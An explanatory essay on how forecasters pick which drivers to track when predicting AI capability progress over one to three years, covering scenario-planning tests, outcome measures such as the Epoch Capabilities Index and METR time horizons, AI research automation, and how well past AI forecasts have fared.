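# Choosing which drivers to track when forecasting AI progress over the next one to three years

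## What a driver is, and the three tests it must pass

Governments, companies and research groups forecast how quickly AI systems will become more capable over the next one to three years to help them plan. They often begin by extending the recent trend, then ask what could push progress above or below it. The factors that could do this are the drivers of AI progress, and there are many candidates. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) lists 28 uncertainties about the future of AI, eight of them about capability alone. The think tank CFG (Centre for Future Generations) started a similar exercise with 25 factors and filtered them down to nine.

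A forecaster can't follow 25 things closely enough to notice when one changes, so they have to choose. *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), a regularly updated outlook for European decision-makers from Germany's appliedAI Institute, gives three tests for choosing a driver. The driver should be uncertain over the forecast period, affect the speed of progress, and be observable by outsiders.

### What goes into AI progress

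An AI model is, roughly, a very large set of numbers. Developers train it by running data through it and adjusting the numbers until its outputs improve. Training takes computing power, or "compute", supplied by tens of thousands of specialised chips working together in a data centre. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the compute used to train the leading models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010. Models also need compute each time somebody uses them. Since 2024, developers have used more compute at that stage so that a model can work through a problem step by step before answering.

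Algorithms and training methods determine how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. Combined with fourfold yearly growth in compute, this gives roughly elevenfold yearly growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for algorithmic improvements. The elevenfold figure is rough because nobody knows how much the algorithmic gains depend on having more compute for experiments.

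Training data for the leading models has grown by a factor of about 2.6 a year. The Government Office for Science notes that public text written by humans may run out before 2030, though AI-generated data and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) may fill the gap. All of this takes money, and the cost of the compute for a leading model grew by a factor of 2.8 a year from 2015 to 2024. Researchers supply the ideas and decide which experiments get the chips. Their contribution is harder to measure. Hobbs and colleagues give no growth rate for it, but they observe that talent is concentrated in a few companies, which could speed progress up or slow it down.

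The remaining input is AI itself. Developers already use AI systems to write and test code, and AI systems have on their own found better algorithms for chip design and for training. If this help becomes large enough, better systems speed up the research that produces still better ones. No other input feeds back on itself in quite this way, although money comes close when revenue from new products pays for the next round of chips.

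### Drivers, signals, outcome measures and baseline conditions

A household that wants to forecast its heating bill for next winter has the bill as its outcome measure. The weather and the price of gas are drivers, because a change in either would change the bill. A seasonal weather forecast is a signal, because it gives the household information now about a driver but doesn't affect the bill itself. The thickness of the walls may matter more than any of these, but it won't change before spring, so it is a baseline condition, the same in every version of the forecast. Over twenty years the walls would become a driver, since the owner might well insulate them. Whether a factor counts as a driver therefore depends partly on the length of the forecast.

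One possible outcome measure for AI is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Using tests by the evaluation group METR, the Government Office for Science puts the time horizon for software tasks at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. Those two points imply a doubling roughly every three months, though the same document gives seven months as the typical doubling time. A driver is something that could account for such a change of pace.

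AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do AI research and engineering, is a plausible candidate. One signal of it is the share of a company's code that AI writes, which the appliedAI Institute puts at about 90% for the AI developer Anthropic. This share is different from the driver itself, because a company could let AI write nearly all of its code and still do research hardly any faster if its experiments took just as long to finish. Direct measurements of the speed-up have been inconsistent. Hobbs and colleagues cite trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large firm in which coding assistants raised the rate of completed tasks by 26%, and another trial in which experienced developers worked about 20% slower with AI while believing that it had sped them up. These trials predate the 2026 models, so they are poor evidence about the size of the effect today, but the last one is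 better evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

The supply of data centres might be a baseline condition in the same forecast. A data centre takes two to four years to go from decision to operation, so companies' past decisions largely determine how many will be running in 2028.

People also often mistake outcome measures for drivers. A rising score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, measures progress that has already happened. Last month's score can serve as a signal, but it doesn't cause improvement.

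### The three tests

The appliedAI Institute assigns probabilities to three projections for the next 36 months: a plateau (5%), a continuation of the recent pace (50%) and an acceleration (45%). The projections differ only in what the institute calls capability speed, the rate at which the range of tasks AI can do reliably expands and its reliability on complex tasks improves. The drivers are meant to help decide between the three projections.

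A driver makes the list only if it meets all three conditions: it is "highly uncertain within 36 months", it "meaningfully affects capability speed", and it "can be tracked via observable signals". The four drivers that qualify are new model designs and training methods, the autonomy of AI agents, the automation of AI research, and robotics.

The uncertainty test removes anything that will turn out much the same in every projection. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* excludes the build-out of compute and energy on this ground. The paper still treats compute as important, reporting that the four largest American cloud companies are investing more than $600 billion in 2026 alone. But it argues that decisions already made largely determine what this money will deliver within 36 months, and that the result affects all three projections similarly. The institute also expects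 quantum computing to make no material difference within that period, so quantum computing fails the test too.

The test of effect on speed removes factors that matter for something other than the forecast. The institute excludes regulation because it affects how people deploy and govern AI, the health of open-source AI because it bears on Europe's ability to respond, and security and misuse because they are consequences of capability, not causes of it. These exclusions are debatable. For example, a law that delayed large training runs would presumably slow capability as well as deployment. But some such filter is needed to keep the list of drivers from expanding to cover every important subject that AI affects.

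The institute excluded four topics, all on the grounds of the other two tests, so it gives no example of a topic that fails the observability test. A hypothetical one is a much better training method that one company has found and kept secret. The discovery is uncertain from the outside and could change the pace of progress a great deal, but a forecaster couldn't follow it until a model trained that way appeared, and by then the outcome measure would already have moved.

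### Where the tests come from

Two of the three tests come from scenario planning, the practice of writing several contrasting stories about the future and checking plans against each. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces its use to the French government, the RAND Corporation and the US military in the 1950s. The oil company Shell brought it into business in the 1970s.

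The economist Pierre Wack headed the Shell division responsible and later described the work in two articles in the *Harvard Business Review*. The first, *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), divides the future into predetermined elements and critical uncertainties. A predetermined element is an event that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain knows that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that.

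Shell's planners learned to separate predetermined outcomes from uncertain ones after a failed first attempt. In France they took two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of the country's oil regulations, and gave each two outcomes. The four resulting scenarios didn't help anyone make decisions. It helped more to study closely why the actors would behave as they did. In every scenario, Iran's reserves would shrink quickly relative to its production, which gave Iran a reason to prefer higher prices to higher volumes. In most, Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend. By 1973 the planners treated a steep rise in the oil price as predetermined rather than as one possibility among several. They were still uncertain about how soon it would come, how high the price would go and how governments would react.

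A factor can therefore look uncertain only because nobody has examined it carefully. Just as the flood follows the rain in the monsoon example, data-centre capacity follows the decision to build it, with a delay of a few years. Predetermined elements like these still affect the outcome, so they belong in the forecast. They go into the trend baseline, which is the forecast made by simply extending the recent trend, and the drivers then explain departures from it.

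Later planners turned Wack's distinction into a routine. Peter Schwartz, his successor at Shell, used an eight-step method. In the fourth step, according to the management-training site MindTools, planners rank the forces at work by importance and uncertainty. *The Futures Toolkit*, the UK government's manual for such exercises, has participants plot factors on a grid by the same two qualities. Factors that are important and certain need action now, while those that are important and uncertain, called critical uncertainties, are used to build scenarios. The manual suggests setting aside factors that are certain and unimportant, and uses "track" only for those that are uncertain but less important, in case they grow. A forecaster with a three-year window would instead focus on tracking the important factors, because minor ones have less time to become major than they do in scenarios, which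 the manual says generally look at least 10 to 20 years ahead.

The Government Office for Science followed the same two-part rule for its June 2026 scenarios. It looked for factors both "highly important and highly uncertain" and chose six: capability, distribution and access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. The list includes labour displacement and global cooperation because importance here means importance for the future of AI as a whole. For someone forecasting the speed of progress, capability is the outcome measure, and the possible drivers are among its sub-uncertainties, such as data, algorithmic efficiency and automated research.

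The office chose these six factors without regard to whether anyone can observe them. They don't need to be observable for its purpose, because a scenario writer decides what value each factor takes. In the office's Slow Burn scenario, capability scores 1 on a five-point scale, adoption 1 and security 4, and a minister considers how a policy would fare in that world. The office doesn't estimate how likely that world is, and Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their four scenarios either. Scenario planners do watch for signs of which future is arriving. A slide deck from the consultancy Monitor Company Group (2011) lists "sense and track indicators" as a separate skill from imagining alternative futures and rehearsing them. But planners can look for indicators after they have picked their uncertainties, and a factor with no good indicator can still make a useful story.

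Someone who publishes probabilities and plans to revise them needs drivers they can monitor. The appliedAI Institute, for example, commits to re-estimating its figures when its monitoring detects a material breakthrough or disruption. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver has a 40% chance of being "on", and that acceleration has a 75% chance if the driver is on and a 25% chance if it is off. The forecast for acceleration is then 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 25%, or 45%, the same as the institute's figure. If outsiders can learn the driver's state six months from now, the forecast will move to 75% or 25% with most of the forecast period still ahead. If they can't, it will stay at 45% until the data show whether acceleration has happened. A driver that is uncertain and has a large effect on the forecast is therefore still not worth tracking if outsiders can't observe its state.

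Timing also matters when a forecast covers only one to three years. Shell's 1972 scenarios placed the disruption of oil supplies in 1975, when a price agreement was due to be renegotiated, but it came in the autumn of 1973. Shell was still better prepared than its competitors because it had thought about what a disruption would mean, but a timing error that large would take up more than half of a 36-month window.

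An unobservable driver still affects progress when a forecaster stops tracking it. In the example, anyone who knew the driver's state would put the chance of acceleration at either 75% or 25%, never 45%. A factor that fails the uncertainty test can go into the baseline, and one that has no effect on speed can be dropped. A factor that fails only the observability test has to stay in the forecast as uncertainty that monitoring can't reduce, and the range of outcomes has to be wide enough to allow for it.

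## Fixing the forecast and listing the candidates

A forecaster has to choose the outcome measure before choosing which drivers to track, because drivers such as robotics and release decisions affect some measures and are irrelevant to others. If a laboratory found a way to make robots much better at handling objects, that would be a major event in a forecast of everything AI can do, but it would hardly affect a forecast of scores on written tests and coding tasks, which robots don't take. If a company finished a much stronger model and kept it in-house for six months, a forecast of the best public model would turn out too high, while a forecast of the best model in existence would be no worse.

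### Three outcome measures

The broadest measure in common use is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from the results of many benchmarks. It assigns each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(a(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits these values to all the known scores, which lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between ECI scores are informative.

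*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the best score at 161 in mid-August, growing at 15 points a year. The best score therefore rose in twelve weeks by about as much as that rate would predict for ten months. However, scores rise in jumps as new models arrive, and Epoch AI warns that Fable's score is one data point.

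A single overall score also hides differences between domains. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, below the older Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Lee's overall score for Astra is 166, three points below the one in the November brief. Epoch AI has also changed its scoring method, mainly to get better uncertainty ranges, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The change moved stronger models' scores by only about one point on average, but a forecast should still state which edition of the index will settle it. A bigger worry is that the index may not track useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the group's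 standard for an employee.

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret, at least at first sight. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The predicted chance of success on a task of length t is σ(b(log h − log t)), where b is the steepness of the curve and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%.

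The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

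METR (2026) calculated that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. By then METR was running short of hard tasks. It had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 had the 12-hour horizon of February 2026. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

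*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the new tasks as much longer and often more open-ended. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful.

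The growth rate of the time horizon is more trustworthy than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 is about five months of progress. A forecast that the horizon will pass 100 hours by some date could thus be five months out even if the forecaster had the trend exactly right. The unit is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. (Whether the trend is exponential at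 all is a separate dispute.)

Time horizons on real work may be very different from those on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used ECI scores to estimate what METR's horizon at 80% success would have been on September 1, and got 26.7 hours. That is 133 times what OpenAI reports for work inside the company, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. Part of the gap could come from Naam's conversion of ECI scores to horizons, and part from internal tasks that nobody could complete. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If this continues, forecasts of benchmark horizons and forecasts of useful work will need to account for different growth rates, probably with different drivers.

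A forecaster can predict the date of a milestone instead of a score. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November the group was concentrating on the Superhuman AI Researcher, for which a company would give up all its human researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think it will probably arrive in 2027.

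A milestone has no current value or growth rate, so the forecaster has to extrapolate some other quantity and guess the level at which the milestone will be reached. In the first-quarter update, Kokotajlo cut his guess of the 80% time horizon that Automated Coder requires from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, this revision alone brings the date forward by about six months. The group has since come to prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding, because the level it would need to reach is less uncertain. Outsiders will also find it hard to tell when the milestone has been reached, because it depends on whether a company would rather lose its engineers or its AI, and a company that keeps both doesn't reveal its preference.

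For a one-to-three-year window, the growth rate of the ECI is probably the most practical choice. It moves with every major release and doesn't require timing people on week-long tasks. A government worried about automated research might still prefer the milestone, because it couldn't tell from a 20-point rise on an index when to act.

### Actual progress or the fastest feasible progress

Two people can agree on the outcome measure and still be forecasting different things. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had never been clear about whether their forecast allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention. Their supplementary materials implied that it did, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some of them had assumed no slowdown. They decided that from then on they would forecast what happens if AI progresses as fast as is technically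 feasible.

Forecasting the fastest feasible progress, rather than what will actually happen, removes policy from the list of drivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody deliberately slows AI down, and a 20% chance if somebody does. With a 25% chance of a slowdown, the forecast for the actual world is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. If a new law raises the chance of a slowdown to 50%, that forecast falls to 40%. The forecast for the fastest feasible progress stays at 60% because it assumes no deliberate slowdown, so policy has no leverage over it.

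According to the paper, the conditional forecast is more informative than one that also guesses at the likelihood of various slowdowns. That seems right for a government deciding whether to intervene, because it wants to know what happens if it does nothing. A company planning its hiring for 2028 needs a forecast of what will actually happen, so it should put policy back on its list of drivers.

The condition is vaguer than it looks. By November Lifland and colleagues were assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is slightly different. A company that uses half its chips to serve customers is not progressing as fast as it technically could, but hardly anyone would call this a deliberate slowdown. A recession could cut investment sharply, but it wouldn't be deliberate either. The November wording therefore leaves funding and the division of compute as possible drivers, but excludes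 laws, treaties and voluntary pauses that would slow progress substantially.

### Whether drivers improve on the trend

With the measure and the condition fixed, the forecaster can draw the trend baseline. Extending the August figures for the ECI (161, rising by 15 points a year) gives about 180 in November 2027 and 210 in November 2029. Starting at Fable 5.2's score of 174 instead gives 189 and 219. The forecaster could also use the trend of the company that has recently progressed fastest. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) estimates a trend of 29 points a year from METR's chart of Anthropic's models, some of them unreleased. If the chart's scale matches the public one, starting at 174 again gives 203 in November 2027. Even before any driver is considered, the lowest and highest forecasts for November 2027 are 23 points apart, or about a year and a half of progress at the August rate.

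In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread open since 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist explains why the choice of trend matters. The growth of the best ECI score roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but the acceleration was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling only in late 2025. That second acceleration may have come from Anthropic making the same change in training methods later, rather than from AI helping with research, which many people assumed was the cause. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's growth should settle at its new rate, but if AI assistance is responsible, it could keep accelerating. The past scores fit both accounts, so a forecaster has to look at drivers to choose between them.

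Research on forecasting still gives plenty of reasons to stay close to the trend. Since 1982 Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have run the M-competitions, in which entrants forecast large collections of real data series, mostly from business and economics. In the first, with 1,001 series, complicated statistical methods generally did no better than simple ones. Averaging several methods worked well, as did letting a trend flatten gradually. In the fifth, in 2020, entrants forecast Walmart sales and could also use prices and calendar events. Machine-learning methods won, partly because they could learn from thousands of similar products at once, which nobody forecasting AI progress can do.

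In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested models that explained exchange rates by drivers such as interest rates and money supply. Even when given the true later values of the drivers, the models did no better over periods of up to a year than assuming that the exchange rate wouldn't change. In the 1980s J. Scott Armstrong reviewed many comparisons of causal models with extrapolation. He found that causal models had little advantage over short periods but did better over long ones, when the drivers had time to change a great deal. A forecaster therefore has to know how strongly a driver affects the outcome as well as how the driver is changing, and one to three years may be too short for some drivers to matter.

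There have been only a few small tests on AI data. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, according to Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra suspected that the trend had sped up and guessed 24. Within weeks METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Starting from five hours, the 196-day doubling time gives 18 hours after a year and the 131-day one gives 34, so the choice of years to fit mattered more than Cotra's adjustment. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would mean almost no progress since January, so the measurement is weak evidence about which trend was correct.

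The AI Futures Project has a causal model that simulates how compute, researchers and AI assistance produce better AI. It was tested in November, when Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. The model did better than a trend line without automation, which would have missed the speed-up entirely, but not well enough to be useful for planning. The test is also imperfect, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and nostalgebraist's explanation would make the true speed-up from AI smaller.

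Lifland and colleagues then compared the model with simpler methods. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, the model's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. A simple extension of recent progress in research judgement gave July or September 2027, and other simple methods gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. Nobody can score these forecasts yet. For now, the best argument for tracking drivers is what happened in 2024. A forecaster who had extended the earlier ECI trend would have expected about half the growth that followed, because the trend did not account for a new training method. The trend is the right starting point, and a driver should move the forecast away from it only when there is specific evidence that something has changed.

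### From money to capability and back

The inputs to AI progress form a chain that starts with money and ends with better models. Listing the drivers at each step gives a long list of candidates, with little risk of missing a whole category.

| Link in the chain | Candidate drivers |
|---|---|
| Money | Investment by cloud companies; revenue from AI products; a recession |
| Chips | Factory and packaging capacity; export controls; a conflict over Taiwan |
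| Data centres | Construction times; electricity supply |
| Use of compute | The split between training, experiments and customers |
| Data | Human text; AI-generated data; tasks for reinforcement learning |
| People and ideas | The supply of researchers; new model designs and training methods |
| AI in research | The autonomy of AI agents; AI research automation |
| Restraint | Laws and treaties; voluntary pauses; public backlash |

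The last row belongs on the list only if the forecast is about what will actually happen, and robotics belongs there only if the outcome measure includes physical tasks.

The chain has two feedback loops, one through revenue and one through the automation of AI research. The August update estimates that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, which takes about a year at the August rate. The update forecasts that this growth will slow soon. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown more slowly than revenue, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The automation loop could be much faster, because a company can use a new model in its own research the day it finishes training, without waiting for more computing capacity to be built.

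Feedback loops make it hard to say which factor is the cause. High revenue can be a result of last year's progress and a reason to expect faster progress next year. Attaching dates to the factors solves this, because revenue in 2026 can drive capability in 2028 but not in 2025.

### How CFG cut 25 factors to nine

CFG reduced its list from 25 factors to nine by filtering on position in the causal chain. It first collected factors that could alter major decisions about policy, investment or research. It then dropped those too far upstream, which act mainly through another factor on the list, and those too far downstream, which are mainly results of another factor. CFG wanted the remaining factors to be as independent as possible, so that each would add something new to the scenarios.

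The published tables list 22 of the 25. Nine are core, among them useful AI agents, automated AI research, powerful models that anyone can download, US-China rivalry, and a multilateral safety agreement. Ten are upstream, including chip supply, a disruption of chip supply through Taiwan, a global economic crisis, and a way around the shortage of training data. Three are downstream: rapid uptake of AI, job losses, and a decisive strategic advantage from AI.

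CFG treated each of its nine core factors as either true or false, which gives 512 combinations. It threw out the ones it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. Some of the exclusions show that the factors aren't very independent. For instance, CFG discarded every combination with an escalating rivalry but no automated AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't race so hard without that research.

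The filter removes many factors that somebody forecasting the speed of progress should keep. Chip supply is missing, though it plainly affects speed, while several core factors, such as guardrails against misuse, are included because they matter for safety or politics. CFG argues that a chip shortage makes automated AI research less likely, so that core factor already accounts for the effect of chips. But it accounts for only part of the effect, because more chips also allow larger training runs and more use of each model, with or without automated research. A forecaster also can't work out how many chips there will be from knowing whether research is automated.

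CFG's own numbers support the same conclusion. Its scenarios start with training compute growing between 2.5-fold a year (in the Plateau group) and 3.5-fold a year (in Take-off). If those rates held for three years, compute would grow about 16-fold in Plateau and 43-fold in Take-off. CFG warns that capability doesn't rise in step with compute, but a factor that differs this much between scenarios shouldn't be dropped from a forecaster's list merely for being upstream. Upstream factors also change earlier, which can be an advantage. Chip supply might still fail the uncertainty test, but that objection is separate from its being upstream.

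Automated AI research belongs on the list, but CFG's definition makes it hard to separate from the outcome. CFG counts the factor as true once AI agents *can* speed up the whole research process at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them that way. The definition therefore describes a capability, which speeds up research only if people use it. CFG quantified the factor with RE-Bench, seven machine-learning research tasks on which METR compared AI with human experts. METR also uses RE-Bench for its time horizon, so a forecaster who took CFG's measure as a driver and the time horizon as the outcome would be counting some of the same test results as both.

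The threefold threshold also leaves out most of what a forecaster would want to know. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR's November assessment put progress at Anthropic at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. At twice the historical rate, CFG's switch would probably still be off. It makes more sense to define AI research automation on a continuous scale, as the speed-up that AI gives to research at a stated date, and to use it to forecast capability at a later date. The dates matter even more with a milestone such as the Superhuman AI Researcher, because that milestone is itself a high level of research automation.

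## Testing whether a driver is uncertain within three years

The chain from money to better models has about 20 candidate drivers, and most of them sound uncertain. To find out which ones are, a forecaster has to write down how far each could move and by when. "Chip supply is uncertain" could mean that supply might be 5% below expectations, or only a third of what was expected.

### Writing down a range

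For each candidate driver, the forecaster picks a quantity that can be checked later, such as the gigawatts of data-centre capacity in operation, and estimates its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles at each of 12, 24 and 36 months. The forecaster sees a 10% chance that the true value will fall below the 10th percentile, a 50% chance that it will fall below the 50th (the median), and a 10% chance that it will exceed the 90th. If the forecaster judges well, the true value will fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles 80% of the time.

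The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of 339 AI experts every month, asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles instead. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030 and gives 9% as the 25th percentile, meaning a 75% chance that the share will be at least 9%. The 10th and 90th percentiles are more useful for choosing drivers, because a driver is worth tracking mainly for the outcomes that would overturn the forecast.

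Each value needs its own reason. For spending on data centres, the median might be based on the companies' published plans, the 90th percentile on another year of upward revisions, and the 10th on lenders refusing to finance the plans. A forecaster who can't name an event that would produce the 10th percentile has probably just subtracted a round number from the median.

The last step is to compare the range with past errors. The forecaster divides each past outcome by the forecast people made one, two or three years earlier. If outcomes have run from 0.9 to 1.4 times the one-year forecasts, a one-year range of plus or minus 5% is too narrow unless something has changed. Converting the range's width into months of normal growth also helps. If a quantity usually doubles every year and its 90th percentile is 1.4 times its 10th, the range spans about six months of normal growth.

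### Missing facts and disagreeing experts

A forecast range can be wide because the outcome is not yet settled, or because the forecaster lacks a fact that someone else already has. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best earlier result was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests). On May 8, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress the panel expected over eight months had therefore happened before the survey closed.

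One way to separate the two cases is to ask whether somebody with access to every company's files could give the answer today. They could say fairly exactly which data centres will open next June, but not how many chips companies will order in 2028. A forecaster can sometimes look up the data centre openings in an afternoon, but has to monitor chip orders over time. Some settled facts aren't public, though, and outsiders are still guessing why Microsoft slowed its building and gave up gigawatts of leased capacity in late 2024.

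Disagreement between experts is different from each expert's own uncertainty, because experts who disagree may each be quite sure of their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that uncertainty within individual forecasters made up 49% of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and disagreement between them the other 51%. For example, they asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (a set of famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

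Averaging the experts' percentiles hides such disagreement. Suppose one expert's 80% range for next year's growth in training compute is 2-fold to 3-fold, and another's is 4-fold to 5-fold. Averaging the ends gives a range of 3-fold to 4-fold, but each expert gives growth at most a 10% chance of falling there. If the forecaster can't tell who is right, it's better to average their whole distributions, giving each half the weight. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the combined 80% range runs from about 2.2-fold to 4.8-fold.

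A driver can be uncertain even when forecasters agree about it. The panel's experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

### How far past forecasts have missed

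The best data on forecast ranges come from an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, about a year ahead. Between 111 and 149 people per question also gave usable 80% ranges. Epoch AI compared the answers with what happened.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
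| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 66.3%, later revised to 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Overall, about 77% of the ranges contained the true value, close to the intended 80%. But five of the seven questions were about benchmarks, which measure outcomes. The ranges did worse on the other two, which were about possible drivers (money and public backlash), and worst on revenue. One reason was that the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue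 would double or triple, when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

These respondents were unusually bullish about AI, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Groups with more typical views have made larger errors, nearly always by expecting too little progress. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters gave probabilities of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI later reached on three benchmarks, while domain experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

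In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15, which makes the result less dramatic than it sounds, but the 2026 forecast was still far too low.

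Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the same panel, scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026, including his own. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 40% by the end of 2025. He had also given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, and by his account it seems to have solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters had expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it passed $100 billion in July. Of the five outcomes he checked against his own ranges, three fell inside, and his forecasts for the other two were much too slow.

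Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. That midpoint is a sensible median when both trends are plausible, but the range around it has to include both and extend somewhat beyond the faster one in case progress speeds up again.

People who start from a fast scenario can overestimate progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the pace in their own AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The fact that most people have been too cautious therefore doesn't justify raising every forecast.

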